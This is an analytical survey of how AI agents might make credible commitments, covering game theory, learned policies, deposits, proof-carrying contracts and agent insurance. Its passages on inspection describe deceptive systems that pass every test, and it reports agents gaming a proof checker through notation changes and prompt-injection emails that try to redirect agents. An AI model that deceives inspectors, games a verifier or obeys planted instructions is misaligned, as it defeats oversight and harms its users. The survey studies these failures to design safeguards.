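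In three small coordination games, the agents found the best joint outcome almost immediately. In a harder task, where two agents must meet on a grid to pick up food together, some runs came close to the best known score, but the average was unstable and fell in the later stages. The agents shared the same goal in all of these tasks, so neither had any reason to mislead the other or break a promise. These experiments show that models can use each other's code to coordinate, but they don't test whether code can hold an agent to a commitment it would rather break.

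Lin and colleagues turned to code because neural networks can't easily condition on each other's weights. A network that took another's weights as input would have to be larger than the other, which would then have to grow to read the first. Weights also describe a policy poorly. Reordering a network's hidden units changes the file but not the behaviour, so exact matching would fail even between networks that always act alike.

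A language model can avoid both problems by writing its policy as code, but the commitment then covers only the code. The model itself remains a learned policy and can write a different program for the next game, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents did between stages.

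## The view that no agent can show a complete policy

An agent that writes a program for one game still has a policy of its own, and some theorists doubt that any agent could show such a policy in full. One reason is conceptual and concerns what the unused parts of a strategy are. Another applies only to learned policies, because training leaves much of their behaviour undetermined.

### What the unused part of a strategy means

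In the earlier game, an AI system can stop and get 2, or continue and let its counterparty settle or press. If the counterparty presses, the system can yield or resist. A system that intends to stop plans only to stop, but in game theory its strategy must also include a response to pressing, as in "stop and yield". Rubinstein holds that "yield" is not part of the system's plan.

Osborne and Rubinstein give the argument in *A Course in Game Theory* (1994). The system can't tell whether stopping is best without predicting whether the counterparty would settle or press. The counterparty's choice depends on what it believes the system would do next. If the system planned to continue, the counterparty could base that belief on the plan. A plan to stop doesn't include any later moves, so the strategy has to specify the belief instead. On this reading, "yield" describes what the counterparty believes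 the system would do, and the strategy includes it to explain why stopping is best.

Talk of choosing a strategy is then odd, since nobody chooses what other people believe. A commitment to a complete strategy would partly be a commitment about other people's beliefs. In games with more than two players, equilibrium also requires all the other players to hold the same belief about what a player would do after abandoning its plan, and nothing in the game ensures that they do.

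The counterparty may also have little reason for this belief. Suppose settling gave the system only 1.5 instead of 3. Every result of continuing would then be worse than the 2 it could get by stopping. A counterparty that saw it continue anyway would have to conclude that the system was irrational, had a different model of the game or had made a mistake. Subgame perfection still requires the counterparty to assume that the system is rational, knows the game and makes no mistakes, and so to expect it to yield. Osborne and Rubinstein consider this a weakness of the concept. The assumption is particularly awkward for software, because a program that has just acted inexplicably may well do so again.

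Battigalli, Di Tillio and Samet (2012), in *Strategies and interactive beliefs in dynamic games*, start from the observation that players do not hand their moves to devices that mechanically execute a strategy. If so, a plan can only be a player's belief about its own conduct. They split the usual idea of rationality in two. A player satisfies rational planning if, at each of its decision points, it expects to take an action that is best given its other beliefs. This is a fact about beliefs and implies nothing about behaviour. Material consistency supplies the missing link. If βᵢ(*a* | *h*) is the probability that player *i*'s plan gives to action *a* at point *h*, then

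βᵢ(*a* | *h*) > 0

for every action *a* that the player actually takes at a point *h* that play reaches. In other words, the player never does what its plan excluded. But the condition covers only points that play reaches. Anywhere else, the model contains the player's belief about what it would do and no further fact for the belief to match.

In their example, Ann and Bob are firms. Ann chooses a high or low output, and then Bob responds. After high output, Bob's better reply gives Ann 3 and Bob 1, while his worse one gives both 0. After low output, his better reply gives Ann 1 and Bob 3. Ann ought to choose high output. Yet she can choose low output while being rational and initially certain that Bob is rational too. She doesn't expect to choose high output, so her certainty need not cover Bob's reply to it, and she can still fear the reply that gives her 0. To conclude that she chooses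 high output, Battigalli and colleagues have to assume that she would remain certain that Bob is rational after either move. Similarly, a firm could stay out of a market because it fears an irrational price war, even though it is initially certain that the incumbent is rational.

### Whether the argument reaches software

Battigalli and colleagues limit their claim to settings where players can't delegate to a device. A deployed pricing system is such a device, so their claim doesn't apply to it. Rubinstein's reading is also less persuasive here, because a stored function determines how the system responds when pressed, whatever the counterparty thinks.

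However, delegation only moves part of the problem. Battigalli and colleagues remark in a footnote that an advance commitment is itself a move and belongs in a larger game. In the entry game, the operator's first move would be to deploy the program, and its later moves would include patching the program, overriding it or switching it off. If people make those later decisions, the operator's plan for them is again only a belief about its own conduct.

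I think the conceptual argument supports only a narrower point, that the function exists but nobody has worked out its values. An operator who announces that the system will fight is stating a belief about the software, and the entrant has another. The system is in no better position, because when someone asks what it would do after entry, it computes a reply to the question rather than its response to an entry. Let *f* be the policy, *x* the input that the system would receive after entry and *q*(*x*) a question describing that input. Then *f*(*q*(*x*)) might be "I would fight" while *f*(*x*) is to accommodate, since *f* can be a function without these two outputs agreeing. Such a system's stated plan would look perfectly sincere until somebody entered, and the system would then fail material consistency.

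Running *f* on *x* would show how the system responds, but someone has to know *x*. A real entry comes with a particular firm, price, date and series of messages. *Rational Play in Extensive-Form Games* describes the standard philosophical account of claims like "If the firm entered, the system would fight," due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On this account, the claim is true if the system fights in the possible world that is most like ours except that the firm enters. But with software, many different inputs count as an entry, and the entrant chooses among them. If the system fights 90% of possible entries, the threat won't deter an entrant that can find one of the others.

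Bonanno (2021), in *Rational play in games*, asks why anyone needs to settle what a player would do at a point that play never reaches, since the beliefs of the players who do move are enough to explain their actions. One possible reason is to find out whose beliefs are wrong, but Bonanno replies that confident players have no use for an outsider's verdict. Another is to prepare for mistakes, but Bonanno thinks a theory of rational play shouldn't be built on them. That seems reasonable if the aim is to predict behaviour. An entrant has a further reason to ask, because its own move can bring about the unreached situation and the result will affect it.

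### Choosing a policy before thinking

An agent that wanted to publish a complete policy would first have to choose one. In 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a way of choosing that came to be called updateless decision theory. An ordinary agent observes something, revises its beliefs and takes the action that then looks best. Dai's agent instead compares whole policies from the standpoint of its prior, the beliefs it held before observing anything, and then follows the best policy whatever it sees. In one simple form, the chosen policy *π*\* is the one that maximises

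Σ_w *P*(*w*) *U*(*w*, *π*),

where *w* ranges over the ways the world might be, *P*(*w*) is the prior probability of each, and *U*(*w*, *π*) is how well things go there if the agent has policy *π*. That value includes the effects of other people reading the policy or predicting it.

Suppose the AI system in the entry game thinks that 10% of potential entrants will come in regardless, while the other 90% will read its policy and respond sensibly. A policy of fighting earns 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 on average. A policy of accommodating brings everyone in and earns 2. So the updateless system picks fighting, and it still fights when one of the entrants who come in regardless arrives, although accommodating would then earn 2 instead of 1. It needs no deposit with a third party to offset the temptation to accommodate, because its method of choosing removes that temptation.

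The method depends heavily on the prior. If 80% of entrants are in fact stubborn, fighting earns only 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, which is worse than accommodating. Since a policy can respond to observations, the system could protect itself against a wrong prior with a clause that ends the price wars if too many firms enter. But the clause also weakens the threat, because a large rival that reads it might accept a few price wars to trigger it.

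Real agents also don't know some things they could work out by thinking, such as what a rival's program will do, so they must decide how long to think before fixing a policy. In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described a danger in this decision, which he called the commitment races problem. In the entry game, the side that commits first gets the outcome it prefers, so each wants to commit before the other. Each also has a reason to avoid learning that the other has already committed, because that knowledge would make it sensible to give in. If both rush, the entrant always enters and the system always fights. They get 0 and 1, the worst result in the table for each.

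The race is a particular problem for complete policies, because a policy that covers more contingencies takes more thought to fill in well, and the agent that thinks least has the advantage in a race.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that such races are worthwhile only if the other side gives in to whoever commits first. Suppose two agents can split $10, and the first considers $5 each fair. The second commits to demanding $6 and refusing anything less. The first can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the demand brings in slightly less than $5 on average and the second gains nothing by racing to make it. The first agent sometimes loses the whole deal, but it would attract more such demands if it were known to accept them all. The reply works less well when agents have different ideas of fairness. If the second agent sincerely believes it is due $6, it will hold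 out for that amount, and about one deal in six will fail.

Programs that read each other can also remove the advantage of committing first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious target, an agent gains nothing against DUPOC by committing early to unconditional defection. Such programs help less in the entry game, where two outcomes are possible and each side prefers a different one. An agent can also leave undecided whatever it hasn't yet thought through. This seems the most sensible response, but it means the agent doesn't show a complete policy.

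### What training leaves unsettled

With a learned policy, nobody chooses the response to each contingency at all. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts its weights so that actions that did well become more likely. A common family of methods changes the weights *θ* in the direction

Σ_s *d*(*s*) Σ_a *π*(*a* | *s*) *A*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*).

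Here *d*(*s*) is how often the system visits situation *s*, and *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that it then takes action *a*. *A*(*s*, *a*) measures how much better that action does than the policy's average in *s*. The last factor is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely.

Each situation's contribution to the sum is multiplied by *d*(*s*). If nobody enters the market during training, *d* is zero for entry, and the response to entry drops out of the sum. In practice the algorithm estimates the sum from recorded episodes, and a situation that appears in none of them adds nothing to the estimate. Training on examples of good behaviour has the same limitation, since only those examples affect the weights.

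The payoffs show how little training has to work with. Let *e* be the probability that a firm enters and *p* the probability that the system fights it. The system's average payoff per period is

4(1 − *e*) + *e*(2 − *p*).

Raising *p* changes this at a rate of −*e*. When *e* is zero, so is the rate. A system that always fights and one that never does then both earn 4, so training favors neither. The training algorithm can't distinguish between the two systems, just as the entrant can't after a thousand quiet periods.

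A few entries make matters worse for an operator who wants the threat. If *e* is 0.01, training puts slight downward pressure on *p*. The usual algorithm treats the entrants' behaviour as part of a fixed environment, so it counts the losses from each price war but does not credit the threat with the profit gained when it keeps firms away. Ordinary training for profit therefore tends to weaken the threat. An operator who wants a system that fights has to either stage entries and reward fighting, or train against entrants that respond to the policy, using a method that accounts for their response.

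What the system does after an entry it never met in training depends on how the policy is stored. A table with a separate row for each situation would simply keep its starting values in the rows that training never visited. A network uses the same weights in many situations, so training in one changes its behaviour in others. This is generalisation, and a network with two weights is enough to show it. Suppose the system starts a price war with probability

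σ(*a u* + *b v*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*).

The function σ turns any number into a probability (the e inside it is the mathematical constant, not the chance of entry). The input *u* is 1 when a rival undercuts the system's price, and *v* is 1 only when that rival is new to the market. In training, all the rivals are established firms, and the weight *a* ends up at 2, so the system fights an established rival with probability 0.88. Because *v* is always 0 in training, the weight *b* never affects an action and keeps its starting value.

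If that value was −3, the system fights a new rival with probability σ(−1), or 0.27. If it was 1, the probability is σ(3), or 0.95. Two training runs could differ in this way and get identical scores throughout. An entrant stays out only if it thinks a fight more likely than not, so it should enter against the first system and stay out against the second.

Training did influence the response to entry in both runs, because *a* is part of the sum. Generalisation of this kind is usually helpful, and a system that acted sensibly only in situations from its training would have few uses. A language model also starts with what it has learned from a vast amount of text, probably including plenty about price wars, rather than from a random point. But its response to a new rival would depend on how closely the case resembled that text and its later training, without any check that the response matched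 what its operator had promised.

The operator can stage more entries, with different firms, prices and tactics. Each one covers one more situation, but the network still has to generalise to the rest. Testers have measured failures in such rare situations, and only a proof over all inputs could establish how the network behaves in them without running it there.

### Beliefs that nothing corrects

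An entrant may stay out because it fears a fight, and so never learn that the system would have accommodated it. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993. Each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, but those beliefs have to be correct only along the path of play.

With a learned policy, the operator may share the entrant's mistaken belief that the system would fight. Because nobody enters, training never settled how the system would respond to entry, and the operator sees nothing in the market that would correct the belief.

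According to *Sequential Games*, mistakes like this don't produce new outcomes in two-player games where both players see how play ended and neither randomises. In these games, any outcome of a self-confirming equilibrium is also an outcome of some Nash equilibrium. For example, a false fear of a price war leads to the same empty market as a real threat. With three players, false beliefs can support an outcome that no Nash equilibrium allows. The following story adapts an example from Fudenberg and Levine that appears in *Rational Play in Extensive-Form Games*.

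Two firms are in a joint venture, and an AI system will divide the assets if either firm leaves. The first firm decides whether to stay, and if it stays, the second firm then decides whether to stay. If both stay, each firm gets 1 and the system's operator gets 2. If one leaves, the system must choose between two divisions without knowing which firm left. One division favours the first firm and the other favours the second. If the system chooses the division that favours the firm that left, that firm gets 3 and the operator gets 1. All other payoffs are 0.

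Each firm stays because it expects the system to favour the other. At least one is wrong about this system, but neither will find out while both stay.

Publishing the policy would break up the venture. If the system favours the first firm with probability *r*, the first firm can expect 3*r* from leaving and the second 3(1 − *r*). At least one firm can therefore expect 1.5 or more from leaving, compared with 1 from staying. This is true of every policy, including random ones. The operator's payoff would fall from 2 to at most 1. Bonanno reports Joseph Greenberg's observation that the third player in this game would refuse to answer if asked what it would do. So even an agent that could show its complete policy may have a good reason not to.

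### Commitments between opaque systems

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers how advanced AI systems might make commitments to each other when there is no higher authority. It defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to give others a model of its future behaviour that matches its own model of itself. This is a weaker requirement than showing a complete policy, because a system that was wrong about how it would respond to entry could share its mistaken model accurately and still have perfect commitment ability. Leskelä accepts that an agent's model of itself may be wrong and requires only that the errors be too small to affect bargaining, but that is hard to achieve for situations outside the system's training.

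Leskelä argues that AI systems trained in large, complex environments may be as opaque to each other as human brains are. This differs from the picture common among early writers on AI safety, in which elegantly designed systems could check each other's source code. Humans at least share an evolutionary history and are adapted to cooperate with one another. AI systems trained in different ways by different developers may lack such adaptations, so they could be worse than people at getting others to believe them.

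Better tools for interpreting networks would help, but Leskelä doubts they would be enough. Someone who can interpret an agent's decisions can't necessarily predict what it will do in a particular bargain. Splitting a system into modules might make each part easier to read, but an agent could still use a trustworthy-looking module in underhand ways. Advanced systems might eventually rebuild themselves to be readable, since trust makes more trades possible. Even then, an inspector would have to check that the agent hadn't set something up in its surroundings before the rebuild.

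If the agents can't read each other, a much more powerful system might be able to read them. Leskelä imagines several agents jointly building an arbitrator whose only goal is to verify commitments. Building it might take more resources than the trades it makes possible are worth. It is also unclear how much more capable than the agents it would have to be. Leskelä points out that researchers with 86 billion neurons each still struggle to understand a worm with 302. A network of trust would take fewer resources. If A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have a history together, then A and C can verify their agreements through B. This could work well for a specific promise, but for a complete policy it would only pass along B's beliefs about C.

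The comparison with the worm may be too pessimistic. A map of the worm's neurons shows which cells connect but not how strongly, so nobody can simply run it, whereas a copy of an artificial network includes all its weights and can be run on any input as often as the inspector likes. Optimists can therefore reply that one advanced network may be able to inspect another more easily than the other can hide its intentions. Even an inspector that can't interpret the weights can invent situations in which betrayal would benefit the system and see what the copy does. A deceptive system would have to behave well in every test without knowing which situations were real. Leskelä treats the relative difficulty of hiding and detecting intentions as a fundamental open question.

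The optimists may be right about hidden intentions, but an inspector looking for deceit would have approved both of the pricing systems with different values of *b*. Neither was hiding anything, because the weight was left over from before training. To tell the systems apart, the inspector would have had to ask specifically about new rivals. Anyone can read the answer off a network with two weights, but a large model has billions, and no single one is labelled as the weight for new rivals.

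Inspection also requires a willing inspector. Leskelä argues that this makes it easier to commit to cooperation than to threats, because a trading partner gains from checking a promise, while the target of a threat would rather not check. If inspecting the pricing system takes a month, an entrant can skip the inspection and enter as if the system had never bound itself to fight. Leskelä makes an exception for crude automatic devices, whose workings are obvious without much study. These suit destructive threats but can't represent the terms of a complicated trade.

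## The view that an agent should commit to limits and not to a whole policy

On a third view, an agent commits only to limits, which rule out some actions or attach a heavy penalty to them. This commitment is a partial plan, and the agent keeps most of its policy private or even undecided. The counterparty checks the limits and whatever enforces them, and doesn't need to know how the agent chooses among the remaining actions. This is practically appealing because an entrant that won't spend a month inspecting a pricing system may still be willing to check a bank balance.

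### A deposit instead of an inspection

In the entry game, the operator can make the AI system's threat to fight credible by putting down a deposit of 1.5 that it forfeits if the system accommodates. The entrant doesn't need to know anything about the system's weights. It only has to check that the money is there, that the amount is more than 1, and that the operator loses the deposit if and only if the system accommodates.

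The entrant still assumes that somebody on the other side responds to money. *The Agent Economy* (2026) objects that nobody can meaningfully fine an AI agent, and proposes relying on smart contracts, which are programs on a shared ledger that move money when their conditions are met. The objection has some force, because a network trained before the operator made the deposit may go on accommodating if nothing in its input mentions the deposit. But the operator stands to lose the money, and it can retrain the system, override it or put a fixed rule in front of it. The deposit therefore binds an operator that controls its system, and is a weaker commitment when the operator lacks that control.

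The deposit must also exceed the gain from a breach at the time of the breach. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers escrow, money held by another party, as a way for the United States to make a promise of restraint in AI credible. In principle, the sum can be increased until the promise is credible. But a sum that is very large today might be trivial to a country with powerful AI, which might also be able to steal it back. On a smaller scale, if the market grows tenfold, the gain from accommodating rises from 1 to 10, and a deposit of 1.5 no longer deters a breach.

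Who should receive the forfeited deposit depends on whether the commitment is a promise or a threat. If an AI system promises not to resell a customer's data, the customer is the natural recipient, because it loses from a breach and so has a reason to report one. But the target of a threat gains from a breach. An entrant gets 2 instead of 0 if the system accommodates it, so it would return the deposit in exchange for being accommodated. The deposit behind a threat should therefore go automatically to someone outside the deal, and nobody should be able to waive the payment.

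All of this requires that a breach be detectable afterwards. Posted prices are easy to observe, but the system could post war prices while secretly agreeing with the entrant to divide up the customers. The operator would then keep its deposit because the posted prices would be consistent with a price war.

The deposit ties up capital for as long as the commitment lasts, whether the operator puts up money or, as *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests, computing time. It also removes flexibility that people may want. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends smart contracts as commitment devices for agents that deal across organisations, but also cancellation periods so that people can unwind an agreement that someone has exploited. These recommendations conflict when the commitment is a threat, because an entrant that knows the operator can cancel within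 a week will enter and wait for it to do so.

### What limits can achieve

*Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) models a smart contract as a move that removes part of the game, and proves that having this move is equivalent to being the Stackelberg leader, the player who commits before the others respond. In the entry game, removing "accommodate" leaves only "fight", so the limit amounts to a complete policy, but when more actions are available, a limit can leave the agent several to choose from.

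An agent can benefit from committing only to limits and leaving its other choices open. *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) shows that two players can bring about a wide range of outcomes by committing to sets of actions instead of single actions. For example, suppose either player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can also walk away, which gives both of them 1. If A commits to cooperating no matter what, B defects and gets 5. If A instead commits only to never defecting, it can still cooperate or leave. A then leaves if B keeps the option to defect, and B gets 1. If B also rules out defection, neither can lose by cooperating, and both can get 3. Each player has to verify only one prohibition and doesn't have to read the other's program.

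The exit makes this example unusually favourable. In the games that Bade and colleagues analyse, such commitments generically lead to inefficient outcomes, even when the players can tighten them step by step. Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, shows, however, that the power to rule out some strategies in advance can lead to efficient outcomes in a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. A limit may also bring a lower payoff than a full commitment would. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022) study a leader that can commit only to one of several adjoining ranges, such as a price between 50 and 60. Its payoff lies between what it would get with full commitment and with none.

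Limits can be too loose or too tight. Hart and Moore (2004), in *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, treat a contract as a list of outcomes that the parties may still bargain over, with everything else ruled out. A long list lets the parties adapt to events, but it can discourage investment beforehand. For example, a supplier that has to build a warehouse before it can serve an AI buyer will worry that the buyer will bargain the price down once the warehouse exists. A short list protects the supplier but may later hold both sides to terms that suit neither.

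### How a proof-carrying contract works

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes to block breaches before they happen, whereas a deposit only makes them expensive. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can act on the world only through a list of tools, such as one that books a hotel. With each tool call, the agent must supply a proof that the call will comply with the contract. The call runs only if a small program finds the proof correct. Before signing, the parties confirm by attestation that the machine is running the Airlock software they agreed on.

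The contract contains clauses that must hold at every instant, the list of tools, and a model of what each tool can do. It usually also has a goal, a payment for reaching the goal, and a rule for closing if the agent doesn't reach it. Write *s* for the state, meaning the contract's record of such things as money committed and documents sent. *C*(*s*) means that the clauses hold in that state, and View(*s*) is the part of it that the agent can see. *D*ₜ(*i*, *s*, *s*′) means that tool *t*, called with input *i* in state *s*, could lead to state *s*′ during or after the call. An agent that sees *v* and wants to make this call must prove that

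*C*(*s*′) holds whenever View(*s*) = *v*, *C*(*s*) holds and *D*ₜ(*i*, *s*, *s*′) holds.

The proof has to cover everything the agent can't see and every response the world might give. The agent must also prove that the model allows at least one result. Otherwise a call that the model doesn't cover would pass, because there would be no results to check. Since the world changes while the agent works on its proof, the proof must remain valid for a stated number of the Airlock's control steps.

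The Airlock writes the statement, and the agent supplies only the proof. An agent that could influence the statement might make it trivial. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have exploited changes of notation to do this in a system that accepted Lean proofs.

DUPOC also acts only on proof, but it must search for a proof about its opponent's whole program. Here the party that wants to act searches for the proof, and the proof concerns the effects of one call. The agent's reasoning can remain completely opaque.

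### One rejected call and one accepted call

In the paper's example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The clauses cap spending at 2,000 euros including fees, allow the passport to go only to the consulate, and require a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 for every booked hotel. An AI model rates the hotels using a prompt that both sides fixed at signing. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee, which is separate from the travel budget.

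The agency earns a commission from the Hotel Belvedere, so its agent first tries to book a night there for 260 euros. The price is well within the budget, but the hotel has no recorded rating. The statement that every booked hotel will have a rating of at least 7 is therefore false and has no correct proof. The Airlock rejects the call and returns an error. The agent then requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same recorded 5.

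Next the agent tries the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and asks to book a night for 900 euros. The booking amount caps the charge, so the agent has to show that 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000 and 8 ≥ 7, and that the call doesn't send the passport anywhere. The proof is correct, so the booking goes through, and 1,100 euros remain for the other two nights.

A simpler safeguard that capped each night at 600 euros would also protect the budget. But it would reject the Aurora, even though one night at 900 euros followed by two at 500 totals only 1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the Airlock's requirement is the least restrictive one possible, given the tool models and what the agent can see. Any rule that admits only safe calls also rejects every call that fails this requirement.

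Later, the agent receives an email with an instruction to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. The Airlock rejects the call to send it, without having to recognise the email as an attack. It also rejects a claim for the fee while the visa is pending. Once the consulate grants the visa, the agent proves that it reached the goal and the Airlock pays the 300 euros, whether or not the family approves. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

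### What holds for every agent

The main theorem applies to every agent, including a malicious one, and to every sequence of requests and attempted proofs. It guarantees that the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, that the agency gets paid only if the goal holds when settlement begins, and that a contract with a deadline begins to close by that deadline. The proof is by induction, because the contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses and each accepted call or control step leads only to states that satisfy them.

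This avoids much of the trouble with learned policies. Nobody knows how the agency's agent would respond to a situation that was not in its training, but any action it attempts will need a proof. Nobody has to prove anything about the network itself.

The assumptions concern everything around the agent. The proof checker must accept only true statements, the Airlock must run as designed, and the agent must have no other way to act. The tool models must include everything that could happen during a call, and the contract's records must match the world. For example, the payment tool enters each payment's limit in a ledger before sending the instruction, because a ledger updated only after receipts arrived would miss pending charges. Even then, the payment provider must respect the limit. Similarly, an authentic booking confirmation shows who sent it, but the hotel may still give the room away.

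Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised the framework in Lean, but they haven't yet measured how often agents can find the proofs in time, or what resources the search takes. They treat only one agent under one contract, and leave shared resources and subcontracts to a second paper. Two AI systems that want to bind themselves to each other, like the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, would need that extension.

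### Enforcing the wrong agreement

A counterparty has to trust that the mechanism enforces its clauses and that the clauses capture the agreement. Proofs help a great deal in showing that the clauses are enforced, but much less in showing that they capture the agreement, because someone has to decide what to prove.

Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. Their own travel contract has a similar gap. Its formal goal requires a granted visa and a booking for each of the three nights, but it doesn't specify a city. Three well-rated hotels in three different countries would satisfy it, and the agency would collect its fee. The clauses also don't make the agent look after the family's interests within the limits. If the Belvedere had received a 7, the agent could have booked it for the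 commission and passed over a better hotel at the same price.

One suggested remedy is a "formalizer" agent, which would draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for absurd outcomes they permit. This would probably catch the trip to three countries. It would be less useful where the parties disagree about what they want, or where a clause relies on an expert's judgement. For example, if the expert is a model that rates hotels, a hotel can write its description to raise its score.

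Precise language removes some ambiguity. For example, a formal clause could settle whether buying an existing shop counts as entry. But an entrant that misread the clause would be as badly informed as before, and the Airlock would enforce a meaning the entrant hadn't expected.

### Acts forbidden and acts promised

The Airlock can stop the travel agent from booking a bad hotel, but it can't make the agent book a good one. If the agent does nothing for 30 days, it complies with every clause, and the family gets its 300 euros back but has no trip.

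Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, whose violation always shows at a definite point, from liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) notes that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes monitors that can also insert actions, which lets them enforce more properties.

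A commitment to act still requires insertion when it has a deadline. "Fight within a week of entry" has a definite moment of violation, so it counts as a safety property. But the agent violates it by doing nothing, and blocking calls can't prevent that. Proof-carrying contracts meet their deadlines because the Airlock has its own control routine, which can close the contract and carry out an agreed act such as a refund.

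A mechanism can automatically carry out a promise to act if it already holds everything the act requires. This works for money, documents and passwords, and for a listed price if the mechanism controls the listing. It doesn't work for skilled labour or continuing effort, where the most the mechanism can do is move money if the agent fails to deliver.

| Commitment | What the mechanism can do | What still depends on the committed party |
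|---|---|---|
| Spend at most 2,000 euros | Refuse the call | Nothing |
| Pay 300 euros for a finished trip | Release the escrow | Nothing |
| Cut the listed price after entry | Change the listing | Supplying goods at that price |
| Arrange a trip | Refund the fee after the deadline | Arranging the trip |
| Give the best available advice | Withhold payment if an agreed expert rejects the advice | Effort that the expert can't judge |

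Prohibitions can sometimes bring about a costly act indirectly. Suppose a gate blocks every sale above the war price once a firm has entered. The AI system can then fight and earn 1, or stop selling. If it would earn 0 by stopping, it fights. But if it could earn 1.5 by moving its stock to another market, it stops selling and leaves the market to the entrant. The gate makes the threat credible only if every permitted alternative, including doing nothing, is worse for the system than fighting. If the operator also forfeits a deposit of 1 when the system stops selling, moving the stock earns only 0.5, and the system fights.

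### Insurance against broken promises

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues have built a deposit scheme for current agents, described in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026). A provider registers a promise as a small program that checks a record of the agent's actions. The promise might be that an email assistant will write only to addresses on a list. The provider sets a payout for violations, perhaps 0.1 ether (a cryptocurrency), and puts a reserve of perhaps 1 ether into a smart contract. The contract also stores digital fingerprints of the promise, so the provider can't quietly change it.

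While the agent works, software records each tool call and sends the user signed fingerprints of the record, which expose any later alteration. A user who suspects a violation posts a bond and files a claim. The provider then has three days to send the full record to an independent verifier, which runs the registered program on it. If the program finds a violation, or the provider doesn't produce a record that matches the fingerprints, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise, the provider keeps the bond.

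Hua and colleagues tested the scheme on 709 agent runs that contained violations, and it detected at least one violation in 63.6% of them. It missed many of the others because the agents had recorded a user's consent only in conversation, where the program couldn't read it. When Hua and colleagues changed the agents' software to record such information as structured data, detection rose to 79.8%. False alarms rose slightly, from 6.7% to 7.4% of the runs without violations. In one false alarm, a user had asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife, whose address appeared in the request but not on the list.

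The results behind the average differed widely between tests. In AgentDojo, where attackers plant malicious instructions, the scheme caught 399 of 427 successful attacks. But one of its promises there forbade messages containing a specific phishing link, and a provider could hardly list that link in advance. In a test with customer-service agents, whose rules are closer to an ordinary business agreement, the scheme caught 49 of 274 violating runs with the original records and 164 (about 60%) with the improved ones.

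A larger deposit can make up for imperfect detection. Let *q* be the probability that a breach triggers the payout and *f* the probability that a false alarm does. With a deposit of *D*, the AI system in the entry game prefers to fight if 1 − *fD* > 2 − *qD*, which means

*D* > 1 / (*q* − *f*).

If Hua and colleagues' improved rates of 79.8% and 7.4% applied, the deposit would have to exceed about 1.38 instead of 1. A system that always fought would then lose about 0.10 per entry to false alarms, which seems a small loss in exchange for not having to inspect the policy. But the calculation assumes that every breach is equally easy to detect. An operator that knew which breaches the verifier misses would choose one of those, and for that breach *q* could be so close to zero that no deposit would be enough.

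The promises in the scheme are mostly prohibitions or caps, such as no payments to unapproved merchants and no destructive actions without permission. They don't cover rules that need interpretation, and the verifier can check only what is in the records. For example, if an agent runs a command in a shell, a general-purpose tool for controlling a computer, the verifier can check that the user approved the exact command but not what the command did.

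The reserve has a weakness too, because one fund backs the promise to every user. With a reserve of 1 ether and payouts of 0.1, the eleventh successful claimant has to wait until someone adds money. A provider that finds a reliable way to make its agent misbehave can also do this in its own sessions, file claims and pay the reserve back to itself. Unlike Schelling's house buyer, who needed a third party's consent to escape the bet, the provider can do this alone. Hua and colleagues point out that the empty reserve would be public and would damage the provider's reputation. Users can check the balance before each session, but the provider can still drain the reserve before they file a claim.

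## How accurate the check has to be

An operator that backs a promise with a deposit can offset poor detection by putting up more money. When the promise rests on the policy itself, the counterparty can rely only on its check of the policy, and any check of a complicated system will sometimes be wrong. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even slight noise in the check eliminates the benefit of commitment, so a check that is right 99% of the time would give none of the benefit of a perfect one.

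### Why certainty defeats itself

Suppose an AI system's policy sets the output of an established seller. A rival checks the policy and then chooses its own output. The payoffs below come from Bagwell's example, as presented in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016). The AI system's payoff comes first.

| | Rival's output is low | Rival's output is moderate |
|---|---|---|
| AI system's output is high | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
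| AI system's output is moderate | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the rival can't check anything, the AI system does better with moderate output whatever the rival does. The rival expects this and chooses moderate output too, so each side gets 4. With a perfect check, the system can commit to high output. The rival then does best by choosing low output, which gives it 2 instead of 1, and the system gets 5.

Suppose the check is right 99% of the time and the rival is certain that the policy prescribes high output. Once in a hundred checks, the report will wrongly be "moderate". Because the rival is certain, it treats this as an error and keeps its output low. The system could therefore switch to moderate output, and the rival would dismiss the accurate report of the switch too. The system would get 6 instead of 5, so it switches, and the rival was wrong to be certain.

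If the rival is instead certain of moderate output, it dismisses any report of high output, and the system has no reason to produce more. This is the only equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and it gives the system 4, the same as with no check. The argument also holds for a check that is wrong once in a million times.

### Keeping a commitment 99 times in 100

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. If the system occasionally departs from its commitment, the rival has a reason to take a report of a departure seriously.

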